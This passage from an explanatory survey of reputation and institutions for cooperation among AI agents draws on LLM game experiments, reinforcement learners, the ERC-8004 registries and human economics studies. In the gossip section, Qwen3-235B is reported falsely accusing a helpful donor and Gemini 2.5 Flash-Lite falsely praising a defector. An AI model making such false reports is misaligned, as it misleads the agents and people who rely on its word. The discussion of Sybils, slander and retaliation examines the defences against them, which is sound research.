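| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
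| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |

Six of the eight models cooperated most of the time when a good reputation could benefit them and almost never when it couldn't. A prompt that just encouraged cooperation wouldn't produce this pattern. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, refused only one or two of the 36 donations per game when the end was known, so it must have kept helping when hardly anyone was left to return the help. In a second game, a prisoner's dilemma with no known end, it cooperated 91% of the time without any gossip.

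Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives than chat models, which tend to cooperate too much. The table only partly supports this, since DeepSeek-V3.1 switched between cooperation and defection just as sharply with its reasoning turned off. Some of the zeros may also have a simpler explanation, because the prompts used terms such as "finite-horizon" and a model could have repeated the textbook answer instead of working out what its reputation was worth. But cooperation tended to rise as the researchers raised δ, especially in the reasoning models, which is harder to explain by recall.

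The agents learned from the prompt that others might act on the messages, so they didn't have to discover for themselves that reputations matter. Some versions of the prompt also explained how to check for an equilibrium. This explanation helped some of the weaker models, but Zhu and colleagues found that it wasn't the main cause of cooperation.

To test whether agents used the content of the messages, the researchers added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The others cooperated with it less and less as reports of its defections accumulated. Most models also earned more than a pair of defectors that praised each other and slandered everyone else.

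In the donation game, the reasoning models usually criticised defectors in their gossip, while the chat models mostly made neutral comments. Some messages were false. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a defector for cooperating, and Qwen3-235B accused a donor of defecting when it had just helped, and advised others not to help it. These two models also had the lowest cooperation rates in games with gossip and no known end. All the agents read the same messages, so the false ones didn't create the kind of private disagreement that ruined cooperation in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues.

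Replacing the messages with a single 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents were told which number meant good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. Unlike a single digit, a written message can explain why the recipient disapproved.

These results also change how to interpret an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), in which language models played a donor game. Zhu and colleagues point out that its agents had centralised information about each other's conduct and that its games had a fixed length, so cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. Any cooperation in the experiment therefore can't have come from self-interested agents reasoning correctly about the end of the game. Most of the newer models in the table stopped cooperating when they knew when the game would end.

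### Letting agents choose their partners

In the experiments above, agents had to deal with whomever they met. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet in which agents can also avoid partners they distrust. They ran it with 20 agents, ten of which had a prompt describing them as self-interested and ten as altruistic. The agents used GPT-4o mini and started without any ties to each other. When agents A and B meet, A does the following, and B does the same for A:

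- A writes an assessment of B, or revises its earlier one in the light of the meeting. The assessment consists of a short description and a score between −1 and 1.
- A writes or revises a similar assessment of itself, based on its assigned personality, the meeting and its previous self-assessment.
- A decides whether to keep B as a possible partner for later rounds.
- If A is pleased or annoyed with B, it may gossip to another agent, C. C judges how credible the story is, considering A's reputation and how much of the gossip it heard earlier was credible. C then revises its own assessment of B and may cut its tie with B. It can't form a new tie with an agent it has never met.

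The language model makes all these judgements in response to prompts, without a fixed formula. Ren and colleagues tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma (again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0), a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game where the agent holding the money could break its promise about how to share the proceeds. They also tested the system with parts removed. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

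| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With neither, even the altruistic agents must have mostly stopped cooperating. If all agents played the prisoner's dilemma equally often, an overall cooperation rate of 9% means the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the self-interested agents in the full system cooperated at least 86% of the time.

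Removing gossip from RepuNet made little difference. Without gossip, A knows about B only from their own meetings, which leaves direct reciprocity and a choice of partners. Most of RepuNet's success therefore doesn't depend on indirect reciprocity. This fits Tewolde and colleagues' finding that reputation raised cooperation less than repeated play with one partner did. The gossip also contained little information about defectors. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of it was positive.

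It is much less clear why the assessments worked so well. Agents wrote them in response to prompts about trustworthiness, competence and "pro-sociality", defined as an inclination to help and cooperate with others. Agents in the full system therefore graded their own willingness to cooperate after each meeting, while those in the comparison group never did. When Ren and colleagues took the reputations away, they removed both the information about partners and this regular reminder, so we can't tell from their experiment which of the two kept cooperation up. They could have tested this by keeping the prompts and shuffling the assessments among the agents. If cooperation had stayed near 93%, the reminder would have been the likely cause.

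The choice of model adds to this doubt. GPT-4o mini is the model that kept helping in Zhu's known-end game, and in Chen's experiment it divided its points about evenly however much history it had seen. But RepuNet also worked with Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both reached 95% in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 10% and 25% without it. The result is therefore not peculiar to GPT-4o mini, though the prompts could still explain it.

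Some evidence suggests that agents used the assessments. Cooperators with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut their ties with defectors, so they must have distinguished between partners when deciding whom to keep. Cutting ties with defectors protects cooperators even if they help everyone they still deal with, but it doesn't show that a partner's good reputation made an agent more willing to cooperate in a particular round.

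The altruistic agents are another possible cause, since a few steady cooperators may encourage the rest to cooperate even without reputations. Jung and colleagues examined this in anonymous societies of five agents. In each episode, every pair played a ten-round match. Agents could see the history of the current match and the total number of past cooperations and defections, but never whom they were playing, so a defector could start each new match without a bad reputation.

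In some of these societies, two of the five agents had instructions to stay cooperative and not retaliate. The other three agents cooperated more than agents in a society with no committed cooperators when they ran on reasoning models, but less when they ran on instruction-tuned models. So even without reputations, committed cooperators can raise cooperation among other agents, depending on the model. Altruists alone don't explain RepuNet's result, however, because its comparison group contained the same ten altruists and cooperation still collapsed.

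Jung and colleagues also tested a one-sentence reminder to Qwen3-8B that the move with the best immediate payoff may not give the highest total score. The model played 30 rounds against programs that were either generous or exploitative. Without the reminder, its cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher against the generous programs than against the exploitative ones, and with the reminder it was 80 points higher. The reminder mentioned neither cooperation nor reputation. A prompt can evidently change how well a model uses what it knows about a partner, as well as how cooperative it is in general, so we can't tell from a higher cooperation rate alone which has changed.

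### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learners aren't trained on text about reputation, so they learn to respond to it only if doing so brings them reward. An early study of such learners is *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee et al., 2021). In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) group it with systems where each agent has a single reputation that the others can see. Later systems let learners form private opinions, but either kept those opinions from spreading or passed them along a fixed network. Wu and Silva's agents pass on opinions through a network that keeps changing.

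Wu and Silva used the standard game. In each round, 15 learners split at random into three groups of five. Each learner saw its own reputation and its opinions of the other four, then chose one action to play against all of them and received the average payoff. Learners thought better of anyone they saw cooperate. A learner that cooperated thought worse of anyone that defected, but a learner that defected formed no new opinion of other defectors. Learners then shared their opinions with nearby agents, always truthfully, and averaged them.

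The learners cooperated in about 95% of rounds when they had reputations and ended up defecting when they didn't. This is weaker evidence than it looks that they acted on each other's reputations, because Wu and Silva also added each learner's own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward. Among cooperators, a learner that always cooperates gets 2 points from the game and about 1 from its reputation, for a total of 3. One that always defects gets 3 points from the game but loses about 1, for a total of 2. Cooperation therefore earns more reward even if no agent ever treats a partner differently because of its reputation.

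How far opinions spread made little difference here. Wu and Silva suggest that learners met so many others directly that they had little to gain from gossip. The bonus may also explain this, since it always depended on the whole population's average opinion, however far individual opinions spread. A cleaner test would let learners see reputations but train them on the game's payoffs alone. They would then have a reason to keep a good reputation only if others had learned to reward it.

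The results are more informative in Harvest, a game in which ten learners gather apples on a grid. Apples grow back if other apples remain nearby, but a patch never recovers once the learners strip it bare. A learner can fire a beam that removes another learner from play for a while. Without reputations, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per learner and then fell to about 50 as the learners exhausted the patches. With reputations, it rose above 110.

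Learners aimed the beam at others with bad reputations most consistently when everyone shared their opinions. This is closer to acting on a reputation, although the reward again favoured this behaviour, because a learner lost reputation if others saw it fire at one with a good reputation. Sharing opinions with everyone also produced the largest harvests but divided them less equally. Wu and Silva attribute the inequality to the whole population targeting learners with bad reputations, which then spent so much time out of play that they had little chance to restore their reputations.

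## How can agents cheat a reputation system?

On an open platform, an agent may be able to escape a bad reputation by taking a new name and improve its reputation by inventing satisfied customers. Neither was possible in the experiments above. Tewolde lists tests against deceptive opponents as work in progress, so most of the evidence on cheating comes from economic theory, online marketplaces for people and, since 2026, public registries of AI agents.

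### Taking a new name

The easiest way for a software agent to lose a bad reputation is to abandon the name attached to it, because a script can register a new one in seconds. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how free names affect cooperation.

As in the model of Clark and colleagues, agents from a large population meet in random pairs, and newcomers replace those that leave. They play the standard game with 1 point subtracted from every payoff, which doesn't affect the incentives. Agents can look up the full history of any name, but they can't tell whether a new name belongs to a newcomer or a returning defector.

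If names are permanent, agents can trust newcomers and punish only those that broke the rules. But an agent that can change its name at will can defect, earn 3 points instead of 2, and return in the next round under a new name that everyone trusts. Agents could prevent this by all defecting forever after anyone's first defection, but a single mistake would ruin that arrangement as easily as it ruins contagion. The alternative is to make a new name worth less than an established one. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers cooperate with established agents, which sometimes defect on them.

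How high do the dues have to be? Take δ = 0.8, so that a fifth of the agents are new in each round, and let q be the probability that an established agent defects on a newcomer. If mistakes are rare:

- A newcomer meets an established agent with probability 0.8 and then loses 2 points with probability q, so it expects to lose 1.6q.
- An established agent meets a newcomer with probability 0.2 and then gains 1 point with probability q, so it expects to gain 0.2q.

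An established name is therefore worth 1.8q points more than a new one in the next round. A defector gains 1 point now but loses this difference if there is another round, so defecting brings no net gain on average if 0.8 × 1.8q ≥ 1, or q ≥ 0.69.

At that value an honest newcomer expects to lose 1.11 points in its first round. If it stays for the average time, it gets about half of this back by defecting on later newcomers. The other half is lost altogether, because each defection takes 2 points from the newcomer and gives the established agent only 1. An honest agent that leaves after one round gets nothing back.

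Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium produces much more cooperation when the population is large relative to the rate of mistakes. For example, distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected would add little cooperation, because in a large population somebody defects by mistake in nearly every round.

A platform can replace the dues with an entry fee, F, for each name. Suppose agents cooperate with any name that has a clean record and defect for ever on any other. A defector gains 1 point now and, with probability δ, has to buy a new name for the next round. Taking the new name isn't worth it if

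δF ≥ 1, or F ≥ 1/δ.

At δ = 0.8 the fee must be at least 1.25 points, which an honest agent pays once out of expected earnings of 10 points. The fee must be higher if an agent can cheat several partners before its record shows the cheating.

Fees work badly when some owners are much richer than others. In an example based on Friedman and Resnick's, δ is 0.9 and a fee bothers a rich owner only a hundredth as much as it bothers a poor one. The fee must be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111 points, to deter the rich owner. A poor owner's agent can expect to gain only 20 points by joining, so it stays out.

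Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who each applicant is and certifies only one name per person in a given market. A technique called a blind signature lets it do this without learning which name it has certified. Agents then distrust all uncertified names, and honest newcomers are no longer penalized for being new. But everyone must trust the intermediary's checks. Anybody can copy a program, so for AI agents the intermediary would also have to identify the owner and decide how many agents one owner may run.

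### Running many names at once

A dishonest owner can also keep many names and have them praise each other. Computer scientists call these false identities Sybils. Some of the best evidence on Sybils among AI agents comes from public registries that follow *ERC-8004*, a standard De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed in 2025. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, and the first opened on Ethereum in January 2026. One registry gives each agent a numbered identity, another stores clients' ratings, and a third is meant for independent checks of agents' work.

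*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found no confirmed deployment of the third registry, and the other two were in poor condition.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
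| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A single transaction on Ethereum registered as many as 182 agents, and one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a score of 90. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) explain in *AgentValve* that the flags identify reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source, which suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it. Another analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that registered agents rarely rate each other and that most ratings come from ordinary user accounts. The figures are therefore better evidence of how easily owners can manufacture a reputation than of how agents behave on their own.

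A client can protect itself by counting only ratings from reviewers it trusts. A later version of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that unfiltered summaries are open to Sybil attacks, and the documentation of *erc8004 0.4.0*, a library for using the registries, tells programmers to always supply a list of reviewers. But the client then has to know which reviewers are honest, and an honest new agent is in effect unrated if the client doesn't know any of its customers.

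Another option is to make each identity expensive. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion forum proposed that every agent put up a deposit as collateral, so that ten thousand fake agents would need ten thousand times the capital of one. Like an entry fee, this is hardest on owners with little money. Friedman and Resnick add that a deposit, unlike a fee, requires some authority to decide when an agent has forfeited it.

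Zhang and colleagues instead limit what Sybils can gain. In their system, AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust to particular others, and a client can pay a stranger only through a chain of agents with enough unused trust between them. Suppose honest agents have extended trust to a dishonest owner's agents through only two links, worth $10 each. The owner can create thousands of Sybils that trust each other without limit, but every payment from an honest client must still pass through one of those two links. Honest clients can therefore have at most $20 at risk with all the owner's agents combined. A payment ties up the trust along its path until the client gives the service a good rating, and a bad rating uses up that trust permanently.

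In tests of a prototype, losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 Sybils. But the system needs a set of agents that everyone trusts from the start, and a new provider has to pay for its first link to one of them. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, honest newcomers start at a disadvantage because they might be cheats.

### False praise and slander

Agents with different owners can also lie about each other. Two of them can trade good ratings, or one can post bad ratings about a competitor. In the standard game with δ = 0.8, if a false report makes every partner defect on an agent permanently, that agent's expected total falls from 10 points to 5. Posting the report would cost a few cents at most on the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied.

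The contracts in use stop an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but they can still rate it from a second account or ask a friend to. Ethereum's text of the standard was stricter. It expected an agent, when accepting a task, to authorise the client to rate it. This stopped strangers from posting false bad ratings, but a dishonest agent could avoid deserved ones by withholding the authorisation.

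A platform could also accept ratings only from clients that can prove they paid. More than 98% of the ratings on the three blockchains had no proof of payment and no link to a task. Requiring proof would force a slanderer to buy something from its victim first. The proof is less effective against false praise, because when Sybils pay each other, their shared owner keeps the money, minus the transaction fees.

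AgentValve limits slander in a similar way. A bad rating uses up trust along the whole path, so a malicious client could try to destroy the trust between honest agents by paying through them and then complaining. But to get a path into the honest part of the network, it must first pay honest providers and rate them well, and each complaint uses up trust it gained this way. If paths can have at most four links, a client that has paid honest providers $100 can destroy at most $300 of trust between honest agents. A lower limit on path length would reduce the damage but leave more honest strangers with no path between them.

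### Punishing honest ratings

An agent can keep its record clean without lying about its conduct if clients are afraid to report bad behavior. eBay had this problem when buyers and sellers could rate each other openly. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left ratings in about 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%.

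The timing suggests that sellers were retaliating. When both sides left a bad or neutral rating, or later withdrew one, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers typically answered a negative rating with their own within a day, but took about three days to give a negative rating after a positive one. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions, yet two-thirds of rated users had a 100% positive score.

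Retaliation is even easier for software agents. An owner can program an agent to answer every bad rating with one of its own, which makes the threat believable and takes no effort to carry out. On an open registry, where ratings are public immediately, a provider could retaliate this way against any client that is also a registered agent.

Bolton and colleagues compared two ways to prevent retaliatory ratings. With blind ratings, neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or the deadline has passed. With one-sided ratings, only the buyer rates. Both also remove a useful kind of reciprocity, since many eBay users left a good rating in the hope of getting one back.

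RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, switched from open to blind ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Average ratings didn't change significantly, though programmers received fewer of them. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, which also used blind ratings, buyers reported a problem in 18.7% of their ratings, compared with 1.4% on eBay in the United States. Differences between the countries, such as the quality of the postal service, may explain some of that gap. On Amazon's German site, where ratings were in effect one-sided, sellers reported that buyers rated only about 41% of transactions.

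eBay kept its old ratings and added a detailed rating that only buyers could give and that sellers couldn't trace. Bolton and colleagues had warned that frightened buyers might then leave a good public rating and an honest detailed one, which would confuse newcomers who didn't know which to believe.

Letting traders withdraw bad ratings after settling a dispute gives a retaliator something to bargain with. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) found that in laboratory markets, this option led traders to distort their ratings strategically and made them less trusting and less trustworthy.

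### Deleting bad entries

Restaurants sometimes bribe customers to remove bad reviews. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, the economist Harry Pei models a population in which every player can erase parts of its own record. After each round, a player sees the new entry in its record and decides whether to keep or erase it, but it can't forge entries. Partners see the remaining entries but not their dates or how many rounds the player has played.

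A player can therefore defect, erase the evidence and start the next round with the record it had before. Defecting can't worsen its prospects, so others can motivate it to cooperate only by promising to treat it better later. Once it has the best possible record, they have nothing more to offer, and it defects from then on.

This limits how many times a player will cooperate in its life. Let w be the weight a player puts on the next round, which is its chance of still being there multiplied by how much it values a point in that round relative to one now. In the standard game, Pei's proof implies that a player cooperates at most 3w/(1 − w) times on average. If it values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now, the limit is less than 27 times, however long it lives. Players that live for 100 rounds on average can then cooperate in at most 25% of their rounds, and players that live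 for 1,000 rounds in at most 2.7%.

Pei finds an equilibrium with some cooperation when players' lives are neither too short nor too long. Players who have never cooperated ("juniors") cooperate with those who have ("seniors"), and seniors defect on everyone. A junior cooperates in order to become a senior and exploit later juniors. Very short-lived players don't cooperate, since they won't be around for the reward. Very long lives also destroy cooperation, even though longer lives usually help it by giving agents more to lose. The population fills up with seniors, who have nothing left to gain by cooperating, and too few juniors remain to make becoming a senior worthwhile.

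This arrangement needs the gain from exploiting a cooperator to exceed the loss from being exploited, the opposite of what Clark and colleagues' simple records need. It could work, for example, if an exploited agent got 0.5 points instead of 0. When gain and loss are equal, as in the standard game, Pei proves that no cooperation is possible at any lifespan if records depend only on a player's own conduct, at least in equilibria that survive small private differences in players' payoffs.

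The remedy is to make missing ratings visible. If a platform shows only the average rating from the last six months, a seller that erases every new rating can't keep relying on old ones. Showing the last ten ratings wouldn't help, because the seller would keep the same ten forever. But with a six-month average, an honest agent also loses standing if it has had no recent customers or if they didn't rate it. On the ERC-8004 registries, a client that revokes a rating leaves a visible mark, but the ratings registry doesn't count the deals that nobody rated.

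### What a stable name leaves open

Even a permanent name with an accurate record may stop referring to the same agent. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and it points to a description that the owner can edit. The ratings stay with the token's number even if the software behind it changes.

A developer on the *ERC-8004* forum objected that an agent's signature doesn't include its language model, although agents can behave very differently depending on the model. For example, an owner could keep every rating after replacing GPT-4o mini with o4-mini, which in Zhu and colleagues' experiment helped far less when it had nothing to gain. Changing the prompt is even easier, and one added sentence can change an agent's behaviour, as Jung and colleagues' reminder did.

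How much a change of model matters depends on whether clients use the reputation to deter cheating or to predict behavior. The owner still has a reason to prevent cheating, because it loses business if the new model cheats. But the old ratings are poor evidence of how the new model will behave, especially if it fails in ways the owner didn't expect.

Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good name gives traders a reason to behave well until they leave. However, a buyer may want the name only to cheat as many clients as possible before its ratings fall. Since sales are visible on the blockchain, clients could ignore ratings from before the latest sale. Honest buyers would then start as newcomers, and agents about to leave would have less reason to protect a name they could no longer sell for much.

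An agent can also have several stable names that nobody can connect. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes one agent on three blockchains with three identities, each with its own score, and no proof on any of the blockchains that they belong to the same agent. Owners can list an agent's other identities in its description, but the registry doesn't verify the list, so an owner can leave out the one with bad ratings.

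## What does an institution add, and who pays for it?

Reputation deters an agent from defecting only if others find out what it did and it can't discard its record. An institution can change what agents earn so that defection is unprofitable in the round where it happens. This works even between agents that will never meet again, but somebody has to run the institution and fund it.

### How large a sanction must be

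Suppose an institution detects a defection with probability p and then imposes a sanction S. A defector expects to lose pS. In the standard game, defecting gains 1 point whatever the partner does, so cooperation is the better choice if

pS > 1, or S > 1/p.

In any social dilemma, the sanction times the chance of detection must exceed the gain from defecting. If the institution detects half of all defections in the standard game, the sanction must be above 2 points. With a sanction of 3, a defector loses 1.5 on average, and the expected payoffs become:

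| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Cooperating now earns half a point more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. Repetition and reputation leave mutual defection as a second equilibrium, but a reliable sanction of this size removes it.

The institution is worth having only if it costs each agent less than the 1 point per round that the agent gains when mutual cooperation replaces mutual defection. If checking a move costs 0.2 points and the institution checks half of all moves, the cost is 0.1 points per agent per round. Fines can't cover this, because if they work, almost nobody has to pay one. Checking one move in ten and raising the fine above 10 points would cut the cost to 0.02 points. But an agent with only 5 points to lose won't fear a 10-point fine any more than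 a 5-point one, so the institution must catch more than one in five of its defections.

### Punishment by peers

The simplest design has no separate body at all. Agents watch each other and punish defectors at their own expense.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested this on 112 students in Zurich. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the other three gained 1.2 between them, the same ratio of benefit to cost as in the standard game. Each player earned 32 tokens if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. A single free-rider among three full contributors earned 44.

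Each player took part in ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then assign them points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. The first point assigned to a target cost the punisher 1 token, and further points cost progressively more. Punishing a lone free-rider was therefore cheap if the other three players all joined in. One point from each would cut its earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing.

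Everyone knew which round was the last, and players couldn't recognise each other from one round to the next. Purely selfish players would never punish under these conditions, so they would expect no punishment and never contribute. The table shows the average contribution in the final round, out of 20 tokens.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New groups every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
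| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment. When players were punished after holding something back, they contributed more in the next round 89% of the time.

Punishment also destroyed tokens. The fixed groups earned less with punishment than without it for the first three rounds, but about 20% more by the last round. In the groups that changed every round, punishment increased earnings only in the last two rounds.

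Fehr and Gächter suggest that people punish because they strongly dislike being the "sucker" who cooperates while others free-ride. An artificial agent that maximises its own points has no such motive. It will punish defectors only if its designer gives it a reason to or it expects punishing to earn it more points later.

### Getting someone to pay

Without such a motive, second-order free-riding is the better choice, because punishers earn less than agents that cooperate without punishing. If users copy the agents that earn the most, punishers become rarer, and each remaining punisher has more defectors to deal with.

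*Cooperation, punishment, emergence of government and the tragedy of authorities* (Vilela Mendes and Aguirre, 2009) modelled a population of punishers, who always worked and shared the burden of punishing, and shirkers, who worked only as much as the risk of punishment made worthwhile. In a group of 20, punishers had to make up at least 57% of the population at the start, or shirkers took over. Halving the chance that punishers acted against a shirker raised the required share to about 85%. These percentages depend on illustrative payoffs, but they show how much peer punishment can depend on starting with many punishers.

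Pooled funding avoids this by having every agent pay a fee in advance to a central enforcer, which does the checking and sanctioning. With the fee of 0.1 points from the example above, mutual cooperation leaves each agent with 1.9. An agent that kept the fee while the others paid would have 2, so the fee creates a new but small dilemma. The enforcer can identify and fine every non-payer, and any fine above 0.1 makes paying the better choice. A platform can simplify this further by deducting the fee from each transaction.

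Peers could also punish those who fail to punish. But then they must watch who punished whom, whether anyone failed to punish a non-punisher, and so on. A single rule could cover all these cases if it required agents to punish anyone who breaks it, including by failing to punish. Every agent would still need to observe the others' punishments as well as their moves.

Another answer is to let agents decide whether to join. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 people in groups of 12. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to contribute to its project. Players in the community with sanctions could spend a token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. Many avoided that community at first. By the final round, 93% had chosen it, and they contributed 19.3 tokens on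 average, compared with 3.2 in the other community. They earned 51.4 tokens, just under the 52 they would have earned if everyone had contributed everything and nobody had punished.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European labs (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). In five labs, the result met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the final round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the advantage in earnings was not statistically significant.

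Joining didn't remove second-order free-riding, since members could still leave punishment to each other. Joining still worked, partly because punishment became rare once most members contributed. The design also kept outsiders from benefiting from the members' project. On a platform, agents that join a scheme would also need to recognise outsiders and refuse to cooperate with them. Otherwise an agent could stay out, avoid the sanctions and still benefit from the members' cooperation.

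### When offenders hit back

Fehr and Gächter's players learned how much they had been punished, but not by whom. On many platforms, an agent would know who had punished it and could retaliate.

Suppose agents in the standard game can give up 1 point to lower another agent's score by 3, the same ratio as in Gürerk's experiment. An agent that keeps cooperating with a defector earns 0 per round, and would earn 2 if the defector reformed. Punishing is therefore worthwhile if it produces even one round of cooperation. If the defector retaliates the same way, the punisher loses 4 points and needs two such rounds to break even. The pair loses 8 points, as much as it would gain from four rounds of mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection.

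The public goods experiment in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) allowed this kind of retaliation. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. In the working paper behind the article (Nikiforakis, 2004), cooperation declined both in fixed groups and in groups that changed, and participants wasted tokens on confrontations. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also cite evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players have more punishment strategies available.

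People sometimes retaliate even when they have to guess who punished them. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a version of the Zurich experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed the same for ten rounds, and a punisher could spend 1 token to make another member lose 3. In some cities, students punished those who had matched or exceeded their own contribution about as harshly as they punished free-riders. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

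| | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Across the 16 cities, average contributions tended to be lower where cooperators were punished more, with a correlation of −0.90. In Athens, punishment did not raise contributions, and because it also destroyed tokens, students there earned less with it than without it.

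Revenge probably explains much of this. Students who had received more punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, such as a wish to dominate or a dislike of people who seem too generous. Students also punished cooperators more in countries with weaker rule of law. This correlation doesn't prove that better courts would reduce revenge. Even so, Herrmann and colleagues see the damage from antisocial punishment as a further reason to give the state control of punishment.

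A central enforcer is harder to retaliate against than an individual punisher. Everyone pays fees to fund it, so an offender can't hurt it by refusing to cooperate with it. It can also keep secret who reported the offence, which protects witnesses as blind ratings protect buyers. Vilela Mendes, in *Network dependence of strong reciprocity*, gives protection from retaliation as one reason societies create central authorities.

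### A mediator that plays for both sides

Some institutions prevent defection without having to punish anyone. One is a mediator, a third party that chooses moves for any agent that delegates its decision to it. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues tested, the mediator's plan is public, so agents know in advance what it will do in every case. For the standard game, it could follow this plan:

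- If both agents delegate, cooperate for both.
- If only one delegates, defect for that one.

An agent can still make its own move instead of delegating. The full game is then:

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

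If the partner delegates, the agent gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by doing anything else. If both delegate, they are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate. An agent also takes no risk by delegating, because against a partner that makes its own move it earns the same as it would by defecting. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but only because neither agent gains by delegating alone.

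Each of the two delivery-routing agents could send its traffic data to a mediator, which would pass on both sets or neither. The mediator wouldn't have to detect defections, because it would make the moves itself. But the agents must trust it to follow its plan, and it needs control over whatever they are exchanging. It couldn't, for example, guarantee that the data was accurate.

The plan is more fragile in larger groups. If a mediator cooperates only when all ten members of a group delegate, and each independently does so 95% of the time, all ten will delegate in only about 60% of rounds. The mediator could keep cooperating for the other nine when one agent doesn't delegate, but then each agent would have an incentive to be that one.

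### A contract that moves payments

A contract changes the payoffs by moving points between the players. Unlike a fine that nobody receives, it doesn't destroy any. Suppose both agents agree that if one defects on a cooperator, it must pay the cooperator t points. Facing a cooperator, an agent then earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Facing a defector, it earns t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if t is above 1. With t = 2, the game becomes:

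| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

An agent now earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to sign, since each expects 2 points with the contract and 1 without it. But if each expects the other to refuse, neither gains by signing alone, so they can still end up defecting.

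The contract takes effect only after both agents accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier result that players can't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by each making a separate promise of payment. They found that contracts and mediators raised cooperation among language models more than repetition or reputation did.

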